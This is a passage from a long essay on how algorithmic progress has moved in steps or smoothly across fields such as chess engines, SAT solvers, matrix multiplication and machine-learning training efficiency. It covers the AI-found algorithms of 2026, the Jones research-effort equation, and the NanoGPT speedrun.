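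One jump is too few to estimate a rate, and the true chance of another may be zero, because the pause after a field's last improvement looks like any other pause. The growth rate for Fourier transforms did not change from 1965 to 2026, and the one for comparison sorting has not changed since 1945. For six decades neither improved, although only sorting had reached its limit.

### Eleven cases

For the four problems whose records changed in autumn 2026 (3-SAT, matrix multiplication, Fourier transforms and integer multiplication), the later pace and the remaining distance are given as they stood just before the change.

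| Problem | Measure | Early pace | Later pace | Kind of limit | Distance then left | Slow stretch broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo | About 50 a year (to 2013, including hardware) | About 30 a year (2023–26, fixed hardware) | Perfect play | Unknown | Yes, 2020 |
| SAT solvers | Unsolved problems out of 200 | 27% fewer a year (2003–08) | 13% fewer a year (2008–19) | None known for typical formulas | Unknown | Yes, several times |
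| 3-SAT, hardest formulas | c in 2^(cn) steps | 1 to 0.69 (by 1985) | 0.69 to 0.39 (after 1985) | Conjecture, now refuted | 0.39, since c can approach 0 | Yes, 2026 |
| Linear programming | Solver speed | 66% a year (1988–2004) | 12% a year (2001–20) | Weak lower bound | Unknown | Yes, on GPUs, 2020s |
| Mixed-integer programming | Solver speed | 90% a year (1991–2007) | 16% a year (2019–23) | None known | Unknown | Yes, 1998; the latest has not been |
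| Matrix multiplication | Steps for a million rows | 33% a year (1969–90) | 0.2% a year (1990–2026) | Proof (2026) | Fivefold | Yes, 2026 |
| Fourier transform | Growth rate | n² to n log n (1965) | No change (1965–2026) | Proof (2026) | Four- to fivefold for a million samples | Yes, 2026 |
| Integer multiplication | Growth rate | n² to n log n log log n (1960–71) | To n log n (1971–2019) | Conjecture, now refuted | Unknown | Yes, 2026 |
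| Compression | Size of a Wikipedia file | 13% a year (2006) | About 1% a year (2023–26) | Entropy, which nobody can calculate | Unknown | Yes, 2023–24 |
| Sorting | Comparisons | n² to n log n (1945) | No change in growth rate | Proof | At most 2.5% for a million items | No |
| Grid equations | Growth rate | About n^2.3 to n (1960s) | No change | Proof | Constant factors only | No |

A slow stretch ended in nine of the eleven cases. That share is far too high to apply to other problems, because these cases are famous. Only about a fifth of textbook problems with possible room for improvement get a better growth rate in a decade. The four breaks of autumn 2026 also came within a few weeks of each other, all from AI-written proofs, so they are closer to one event than to four independent ones.

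### Why averages look smooth

A chess rating summarises thousands of games, and a solver's speed summarises hundreds of formulas or plans, but the matrix multiplication exponent describes a single problem. This difference alone can make progress look smooth in the first two records and stepped in the third.

Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds on each of ten problems. The time for each problem falls once, to 10 seconds, when somebody finds a trick that suits it. This happens for four problems in the first period, three in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. The typical time below is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten solving times.

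| Period | Problems that improve | Typical time (seconds) | Speed-up | Total time (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | – | 1,000 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 39.8 | 2.5 | 640 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 370 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 190 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 100 | 1.9 |

Improvement in the typical time slows smoothly, although no individual problem improved gradually. Improvement in the total time does not slow, because the few slow problems that remain make up a growing share of it.

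The satisfiability competitions that Grace studied show the same effect. Gains on individual problems were erratic, but they averaged roughly 10 percent a year.

The slowdown in the example means that few problems are left that the tricks haven't already improved. It doesn't show whether a second set of tricks exists. Averaging smooths a curve only when the improvements come at different times, so a method that made all ten problems faster at once would make the average jump too, as it did for chess engines in 2020 and for integer programming in 1998.

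*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) presents a theoretical model with a similar structure. The model multiplies several components, each of which rises quickly and then levels off. Overall growth slows as each component levels off, and stops after the last. In this model, a gradual slowdown is a sign that growth will end, but only because the number of components is fixed from the start. Chess programmers, by contrast, added a new component, the neural network, when the old ones had nearly levelled off.

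Annual rates smooth a record over time in the same way, as they did for the maximum subarray problem. Li and colleagues also plotted the histories of single problems, and found that the travelling salesman problem improved enormously in one jump, with its first fast approximate method, while finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points improved in small steps.

### Measured rates of jumps

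*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump in technological progress by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it is. If a record has been rising by 3 units a year and then rises by 60 units in four years, that is 20 years of progress in four, or a jump of 16 years. Of 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to explosives, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years. Twelve had a jump of more than a century that also clearly departed from the earlier trend. These large jumps averaged about one per trend per thousand years. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound.

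The results also depend on which curve one extends. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if the trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if ship size was already growing faster than exponentially.

Between 1984 and 2018, chess ratings never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. The neural network of 2020 would not have counted as such a jump either, because it was worth roughly three years of progress. It added 174 Elo in fast games, while the four previous upgrades had added 232 in about four years. The matrix multiplication exponent, by contrast, fell by 0.0043 between 1990 and August 2026 and then by 0.121 within two months. The second drop equals about 1,000 years of progress at the rate since 1990, or 360 years at the faster rate since 2021.

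Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested how well smooth and stepped curves predicted the last five years of records for 25 technologies, including lamps, printers and batteries. Their Step And Wait model keeps performance flat between steps and estimates the size and timing of the next step from past ones. Its median error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.20, compared with 0.27 for the best S-shaped curve and 0.45 for exponential growth. Assuming no improvement gave 0.24, which beat every smooth curve. However, five years is a short test, and average waits between steps ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic memory to almost 20 for incandescent lamps.

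Electronic components also improve in bursts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tracked 29 properties, such as memory speed, through distributors' catalogues. It counted a rise of more than about 26 percent between observations as a large advance. Of 63 episodes of large advance, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with a large advance, the first year supplied 79 percent of the gain on average, though this figure is inflated because the windows were chosen to start with a large advance.

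They then tried to forecast large advances for 204 properties. Adding 20 facts about the products and manufacturers on the market made the forecasts worse than those based on each property's history alone.

### Whether a long wait predicts a longer one

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied 6.8 million attempts in nine domains, including 19 programming contests on NP-hard problems. They found that the more attempts had passed since the last record, the more attempts the next one tended to take. This contradicts the step model's assumption that the chance of a gain doesn't depend on the length of the wait.

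They explain this by combining radical attempts, which start afresh, with incremental ones, which change one part of the current best solution. A success makes the next part worth working on, so records come in clusters. In their model, if people have made n attempts, the last q of them without a record, the chance of waiting more than w further attempts is about

n / (n + w) × q / (q + w)

Suppose researchers have worked on a problem at a steady rate for 60 years. The chance of a new record within the next ten years is 71 percent if the last record is five years old, and 36 percent if it is 30 years old. Many of these new records would be tiny improvements.

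AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* supports a constant chance instead. Among notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia, about half remained unproved after 100 years, and the data closely fitted a constant chance of proof, about 7 percent per decade. These data predate the AI proofs of 2026, so the rate is out of date. The two findings may be compatible, because Yin and Wang count attempts rather than years, and a famous problem may attract more attempts as it ages. Tasks with long waits may also just be harder. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that the chance of an advance fell as the wait grew, but they could no longer distinguish this pattern from luck after allowing for slow changes in the overall rate.

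### Signs of a nearby limit

The size of the latest gains was a very poor predictor of the size of the next ones. In matrix multiplication, records that each saved well under 1 percent of the steps came just before the improvements that saved 80 percent.

Rarer records are no better as a sign of an approaching limit. *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) recounts Alfréd Rényi's classical result about independent random attempts drawn from the same distribution. The nth attempt has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, whether or not the results have an upper limit. On average, the first 100 attempts produce about five records, and the next 9,900 produce fewer than five more. Records can also become rarer because people can't see each other's work. In Yin and Wang's programming contests, competitors set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the best solutions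 as when they couldn't.

People have also mistaken long standstills for limits. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) recounts that people thought for centuries that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices had to grow as n³. Strassen reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, and found a method with seven when the proof failed. Integer multiplication seemed to be approaching n log n, but that was not its limit either.

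Four of the eleven fields have reached a proven limit on their growth rate, and none reached it gradually. Sorting and grid equations each got there in a single large step. Matrix multiplication went through a long series of shrinking gains that stalled far short of the limit, and then new methods closed the remaining gap within two months. The growth rate for Fourier transforms had not changed for six decades before it fell to its limit in autumn 2026. Four cases are few, but they do not support the idea that a gradual slowdown indicates a nearby limit.

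The reliable sign of an approaching limit was a lower bound on the problem itself that was close to what the best known method achieved and had no restrictions that a new method could avoid. Morgenstern's bound for Fourier transforms was close to the usual algorithm, but it covered only algorithms without large constants, and the limit turned out to be lower when they were allowed. As of August 2026, the catalogue entry *Matrix Multiplication* still listed no lower bound that grew faster than n², only limits on what one method could achieve.

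## Fewer researchers or fewer ideas

A stalled field may have reached its limit, run out of ideas or lost its researchers. If no lower bound shows that the limit has been reached, distinguishing a shortage of ideas from a shortage of researchers requires a record of effort as well as progress. Even then, a fall in effort may be a result of the stall rather than its cause, since researchers tend to leave a field once it stops producing results.

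### How many problems had reached their limit

For each of the 113 textbook problems in Sherry and Thompson's survey, Liu looked for the highest lower bound in the literature and divided the best algorithm's growth rate by it. If the result was a constant, Liu counted the algorithm as optimal.

One such problem is choosing the order in which to multiply a chain of matrices. For matrices of sizes 6 × 5, 5 × 8 and 8 × 4, starting with the first pair takes 432 multiplications and starting with the second pair takes 280. The time needed to try every order grows exponentially with the length of the chain. A 1973 method takes n³ steps for n matrices, and one from the early 1980s takes n log n. In 1991 P. Ramanan proved a matching lower bound, so no method can have a lower growth rate.

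By this test, 64 percent of the families were optimal. For 32 of them, the best algorithm takes about n steps, no more than reading the input takes. Another 15 percent had a gap that grows more slowly than n, and Liu describes these as close to optimal. That label is generous, because the group includes matrix multiplication, whose gap in 2021 was about 170-fold for matrices with a million rows. The remaining 21 percent had larger gaps, but a polynomial algorithm could still replace an exponential one in only four families.

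Families that already have optimal algorithms can explain only part of the slowdown since the 1970s, which Liu suggests may be "a triumph in disguise". Researchers improved about a third of the known families in the 1970s. In the 2010s they improved 7 percent of all families, or 16 to 20 percent of those with possible room for improvement. Even if every family had room for improvement in the 1970s, the rate among improvable families fell by roughly half. Harder problems or reduced effort must account for the rest of the slowdown.

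### Which limits lost their support in 2026

About 15 percent of Liu's lower bounds depend on a conjecture, nearly always that P differs from NP, which remains open. Only two, for maximum flow and edit distance, depend on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was disproved in October 2026.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. Turning PREDICTION into PREDILECTION takes two insertions. A method from 1968 takes about n² steps, and in 2015 two groups proved that, if the hypothesis is true, no method can finish in n^1.9 steps, or in n to any other fixed power below 2. They showed how to turn a logical formula with N variables into two texts of roughly 2^(N/2) characters, so that computing the edit distance between them determines whether the formula has a solution. An n^1.9 algorithm would do this in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which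 is impossible if the hypothesis is true.

Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, rebuilds this argument on formulas whose clauses get longer as N grows. The guarantee for OpenAI's algorithm covers only fixed-length clauses. But the assumption that Zhou's formulas require exhaustive search dates from 2026, so few people have had time to attack it.

Liu's quadratic bound for maximum flow was already doubtful because the 2022 method takes little more than linear time. Removing both bounds would at most lower the share of optimal families from 64 to 62 percent.

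A more serious weakness is that Liu counts an NP-hard problem as optimal if its best algorithm takes exponential time. If P differs from NP, these problems have no polynomial algorithm, but they could still have algorithms with growth rates between polynomial and exponential. For example, Liu lists as optimal the problem of colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. A 3-SAT formula with three variables per node can express this problem, so the October algorithms solve it in less than exponential time. About half of the families would still count as optimal without any of the bounds that depend on conjectures.

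The losses were much larger outside the textbooks. Brunner and colleagues estimate that hundreds or even thousands of published lower bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Two other popular conjectures were also disproved in October. The first was that no algorithm could improve on n² steps by any fixed power for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The second was the same claim about n³ steps for APSP, the problem of finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, based on a discovery by Anthropic's Claude.

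For some problems, the evidence for a limit has disappeared, but researchers have not found a faster algorithm. One example is deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on one line. A faster algorithm for this problem would also give one for 3SUM, so the apparent limit on 3SUM was evidence for a limit here too. The discovery of a faster 3SUM algorithm removed that evidence, but it does not imply a faster algorithm for the problem about points.

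Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a note written two years earlier about why people believed these conjectures. The main reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which Gasarch called "not mathematical evidence". The conjectures therefore added little evidence of a limit beyond the slowdown itself, since people believed them largely because of it. Lower bounds proved without conjectures would be better evidence, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes them as far beyond current techniques for general models of computation.

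### The Jones equation

For problems without a good lower bound, the relationship between effort and progress offers some evidence. Economists often describe it with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

Here A is efficiency, E is current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as efficiency rises.

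A loss of researchers lowers E, while a shortage of ideas corresponds to a positive β. The equation has no term for a limit, so a nearby limit would also appear as a high or rising β.

The returns parameter r is λ divided by β. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. This gives a quick estimate of r whenever both rates are known.

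### Estimates for chess and four other fields

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) had the best data for Stockfish. It measured effort by the number of test games that volunteers' computers completed each day, and converted each version's Elo gain into an equivalent gain in computing speed. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a quick estimate of 2.4 for r.

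However, neither grew steadily. A fit to 255 data points gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of about 0.83 (standard error 0.15). By these estimates, doubling the amount of testing speeds up progress by 31 percent, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 28 percent. To keep up the pace after efficiency doubles, the developers would need about 2.3 times as much testing. The estimate of r is too uncertain to exclude a value of 1.

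The number of test games is also an imperfect measure of effort, because it reflects donated computing power and excludes the hours programmers spend thinking. Volunteers may run more tests when a promising idea appears, in which case progress leads to more effort as well as resulting from it.

The conversion from Elo matters even more. Erdil and colleagues counted 99 Elo as a doubling of speed. In the matches described earlier, doubling Stockfish 14's time from ten seconds added only 41 Elo from balanced openings and 61 from unbalanced ones. In the Jones equation, r is inversely proportional to the Elo value of a doubling, so these figures would give an r between 1.3 and 2.0. The developers didn't measure every version under the conditions of those matches, so this range is no more reliable than the original estimate. But it shows that r can be above or below 1 depending on the conversion.

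For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of efficiency. They measured effort by using the OpenAlex database to count the people who had published papers on the subject. In the table, the doubling times for the number of authors follow from the other figures.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Quick estimate of r | Median r (90% range) |
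|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

The last column comes from Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and adjusts it to fit the data. The starting range for r was wide, from about 0.03 to 37, with a median of 1. A single growth rate narrows this range considerably, but it is not enough to tell whether the Jones equation describes the field at all.

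All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes 1, and that estimate has the weakest basis. Its two-year doubling time is an inference rather than a measurement. Erdil and colleagues combined Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years. The result for linear programming depends on the period. Bixby's figure of 66 percent a year for 1988 to 2004 would give a quick estimate of about 7 if the number of authors had grown at the same rate as it did later.

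Author counts are a poor proxy for effort in these fields. Many people who publish on satisfiability study theory and never work on a solver, while developers of commercial optimisation software may publish little. Counting a wider or narrower group can also change r substantially. A small new field often grows much faster than the discipline around it, so with a narrow count, measured effort grows faster for the same progress and r is lower.

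Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated an r of about 0.32 for the US economy, and Epoch AI got about 0.25 from the same data. At 0.32, doubling productivity takes nearly nine times as much research effort, compared with 2.3 times for Stockfish at the original estimate. Ideas therefore seem easier to find in software than in the economy as a whole. But Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, from the economic data, that the measured research had no effect on productivity.

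### Whether faster hardware supplies the ideas

None of these estimates treats hardware as a separate cause of progress. Shortly before Grace's report appeared, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out on the blog Overcoming Bias that algorithms and hardware had improved at similar rates, even though very different people and organisations produced them. One explanation was that good ideas for algorithms are always plentiful, but researchers need faster computers to test many of them. Hanson later added that people may already know better algorithms whose overheads are too large for existing machines.

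If Hanson's hypothesis is right, sequential algorithms, which run one step at a time, should improve more slowly once single processors stop getting much faster, while parallel algorithms should keep improving. Linear programming fits this well. Progress in the standard methods almost stopped after 2004, around the time processor speeds levelled off, and resumed when researchers adapted a 2011 method to GPUs. Tontici's finding that parallel improvements have outnumbered sequential ones since the 1980s is also consistent with the hypothesis.

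Other fields fit less well. Sequential SAT solvers made another jump in 2016 or 2019, and Stockfish gained 94 points on a single processor thread between versions 16 and 19, though its developers used far more computing power for training. The tenfold jump in integer programming in 1998 came largely from ideas that commercial developers had neglected for decades. The similar rates that Hanson set out to explain may also partly reflect which fields people measured, since rates varied enormously among Sherry and Thompson's textbook problems.

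### What a sudden rise in effort found

The AI results of 2026 are the closest thing to an experiment on these explanations, because effort rose suddenly on many old problems at once. The process behind the 3SUM and APSP discovery is also documented. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that were secure only if a related problem was hard. The model instead found a faster algorithm for that problem, using 16 million output tokens and no human input.

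Earlier researchers had shown how to reduce both 3SUM and APSP to computing certain scattered entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Computing those entries one at a time is slow, and fast matrix multiplication wastes work by computing all the others. The new algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which repeatedly splits a matrix product into smaller ones, and skips every branch that doesn't contribute to a wanted entry. Coppersmith's method uses an identity that Schönhage had published in 1981.

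Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other identities, without success, so experts had not abandoned the problem. The main ingredients were more than 40 years old, but no one had found the right combination. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports that algebraic algorithms refuted all the central conjectures that fell within those few weeks. The field had apparently exhausted its usual methods while underusing algebraic ones.

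The gains were tiny. For a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1 percent of the steps, and the hidden constants are enormous. Small gains don't necessarily mean that the limit is close, because the conversions between problems lose much of the gain. One conversion keeps only half of the saving in the exponent, and a further one needed for APSP keeps a third. Researchers had designed these conversions to prove that problems were hard, and any saving, however small, was enough for that. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also left out slightly better exponents because the algorithms were more complicated.

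The surge is an importantly flawed experiment because it changed the kind of researcher as well as the amount of research. An AI model can draw on a wide literature and try many combinations with little effort, so its success does not show that hiring more mathematicians would have worked. The results give some support to a version of Hanson's hypothesis in which faster hardware produces ideas by running the AI models that do the research, even though the 3SUM algorithm uses mathematics from the early 1980s. OpenAI's model also left more than 90 percent of its problems unsolved, and those failures are consistent with all three explanations.

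The same surge of effort showed that progress on some other problems had stalled at a real limit. For the problem of guarding a museum's corridors, OpenAI proved that the simple method already gives the best possible guarantee unless P equals NP. Before autumn 2026, researchers had not found the kind of improvement they were looking for on either this problem or 3SUM, although 3SUM had room for one.

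## Whether machine learning efficiency will follow these histories

Efficiency measurements for neural networks go back only to 2012, so machine learning has a much shorter record than chess or linear programming. Researchers measure efficiency in machine learning much as they do for solvers, by fixing a level of performance and counting the arithmetic operations each new method needs to reach it. Gains on some fixed tasks have shrunk, but broader measures show progress continuing or speeding up.

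### Measured gains since 2012

Hernandez and Brown measured how much training computation later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that Hinton's team entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved every 16 months on average.

Two networks from the years between can be used to check whether progress slowed. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet, and ShuffleNet (2017) needed 21 times less. Efficiency rose by about 107 percent a year until 2014, 70 percent a year from then until 2017, and 45 percent a year from then until 2019. The first rate is probably too high, because AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the images and had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. Stopping there would reduce the total gain to 30-fold and the first rate to about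 71 percent a year, so only the last two years would look slower.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was loss, the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. They started from a formula that relates loss L to the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

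L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Ho and colleagues treated better methods as equivalent to extra parameters and data, growing by a constant percentage each year, and estimated that percentage. By their main estimate, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Because the formula assumes a constant rate, the result cannot show whether progress slowed during those years.

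The table compares this estimate with others. Ho and colleagues summarise the second estimate, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The fourth comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on a single scale. The last comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

| What stays fixed | Period | Computation needed halves every | Yearly gain |
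|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Accuracy on images, many levels | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Loss on text | 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Score across many benchmarks | To 2025 | About 5 months | About 6-fold |
| Capability score, catching up | 2023–2025 | 2 to 3 months | 16- to 60-fold |

The rising rates don't prove that progress has accelerated, because the later measures cover more kinds of improvement. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, while the last estimate also counts later training. In the discussion of the same essay, one reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive its result. Their developers used a lot of computation to make up for weaker methods, so the next models to match them looked like enormous progress.

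Comparisons that keep the same measure throughout give better evidence of acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is an independent evaluator, and its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and an estimate of 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

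METR measured capability, which also rises when a developer uses more computation. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, which is less than outsiders had usually estimated.

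### Gains that appear only at large scale

Totals like these don't show which inventions brought the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablation experiments, replacing one component of a modern network at a time with its older version and measuring how much more computation the network then needed. Most components saved less than half of the computation. In small networks, all the changes together made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

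Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they could not test. Most of the difference seems to come from two changes that save more computation in larger training runs.

The more important was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2017. To reach an easy target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The other was the correction, in 2022, of the balance between network size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest training runs of 2023:

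| Change | Gain in a large 2023 training run |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of network size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total. The effect resembles replacing a simple sorting method with merge sort, whose advantage grows with the length of the list even though the algorithm itself stays the same.

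This makes the measured rate of progress depend on the starting point. The computation used in training runs has grown by about 4.1 times a year. If developers kept using the same modern type of Transformer as runs grew at this rate, their efficiency would appear to rise by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. The gain over the LSTM appears because each tenfold increase in computation roughly doubles the modern Transformer's advantage over it.

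The exact figures are uncertain. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold gain comes from extending a trend across several powers of ten. Researchers have also spent far more time tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times larger than the study's total, and other improvements may account for the difference.

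If most of the gain does depend on scale, measured efficiency would grow more slowly as soon as training runs stopped growing, for example because of a shortage of electricity or chips. That slowdown would not indicate how much better algorithms could become. Researchers might even miss better algorithms during it because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an invention could look useless in a small experiment and still outperform the alternatives in a large one. Linear programming had a similar problem before solvers ran on GPUs, when tests on ordinary processors gave little indication of how well PDHG could perform.

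### The NanoGPT speedrun

One public contest, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), measures training progress on fixed hardware, as the SAT competitions do for solvers. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text, using eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8 percent. Contestants can change the network and the training method but must use the same stream of text.

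The table shows selected records. Those up to January 2025 come from Jordan. The next comes from *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The last two come from *Aster* (2026), a paper about an AI system that entered the contest, and from a post by Wang (2026).

| Date | Time (minutes) | Speed-up since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45.0 | – |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | 1.4 |
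| 11 October 2024 | 22.3 | 1.4 |
| 18 October 2024 | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | 2.4 |
| 17 December 2024 | 3.57 | 1.4 |
| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 | 1.2 |
| About October 2025 | 2.33 | 1.3 |
| February 2026 | 1.59 | 1.5 |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | 1.2 |

Stricter timing rules added about four seconds to the January 2025 record, and the figure for the next speed-up accounts for this. Overall, training became about 35 times faster in two years.

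Dividing the two years into three periods of about eight months gives speed-ups of 15-fold, 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The gains fell sharply after the first period but rose somewhat in the third. The pace in the last period, about 2.4-fold a year, is close to Ho and colleagues' average for language models.

Progress in the first period was so fast partly because the starting program was outdated, so contestants could add techniques that other researchers already used, such as a newer way of encoding the positions of words. Integer programming had a similar burst of progress in 1998, when commercial developers caught up with published research. The contest also produced a new optimizer early on, called Muon (an optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters after each batch of text). Developers have since used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2.

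Most of the first gain came from learning more from each token. The original program trained on 10 billion tokens and the three-minute version on 0.73 billion, about 14 times fewer. The time per token hardly changed.

The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025. A commenter on the post about the later improvements recalled thinking that the contest had "saturated". One contestant, who didn't work in AI and had studied language models for six months in spare time, contributed most of the next 20 percent improvement. One of the new ideas was to start each training sequence at the beginning of a document. The plateau therefore seems to have been at least partly due to a shortage of people trying, as was the long gap between Hutter Prize records.

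AI systems have mostly made small improvements to the record. Aster cut it by 1.6 percent, from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, by reorganising how the program uses memory. Two earlier systems had cut it by 0.9 and 1.3 percent, and another cut it by 3 percent in June 2026. In a related contest scored by the number of training steps, Prime Intellect had AI agents make about 10,000 runs, which reduced the number from 2,990 to 2,930. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods but struggled to find new ideas. Program search on older problems followed a similar pattern, and its small gains were weak evidence of a nearby limit.

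It is unclear how much of the speedrun's progress carries over to large models. Jordan reports that the version of 18 October 2024 cut the cost of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters from $576 to $233, or 2.5-fold. On the original small model, that version was roughly 3.5 times faster than the starting program. The two tests use different measures of quality, but they suggest that some of the speed-up is lost at larger scale, whereas the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows with scale.

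### Irreducible loss and the remaining room

One reason to expect saturation is that no model can predict text perfectly. The irreducible loss E sets a limit on prediction, as entropy does on compression, and improvements must get smaller as a model's loss approaches E.

Gundlach and colleagues subtract an irreducible loss of 1.9 for their data. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.9, so that 1.0 of it is avoidable. If ten times more computation removes 19 percent of the avoidable part, roughly as in their experiments, the loss falls to 2.71. The next two tenfold increases bring it to 2.56 and then 2.43, so each improvement is smaller than the last. A tenfold gain in efficiency brings the same improvement as ten times more computation, so a steady rise in efficiency would also look like a slowdown to somebody who watched only the loss.

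A floor on loss also doesn't set a minimum on the computation needed to reach a loss above that floor. The speedrun's target, for example, stays at 3.28 however close other models get to the floor. Proving a limit on efficiency would require a separate lower bound on the computation needed for training, and no known bound is close to current practice. The remaining room for improvement in machine learning is therefore unknown, as it is in SAT solving and mixed-integer programming.

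Nobody knows where the floor on loss is either. Ho and colleagues left this floor, E, out of their main calculation because their data gave a poor estimate of it, though including it hardly changed the result. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki named the unknown floor as one of four problems with this idea.

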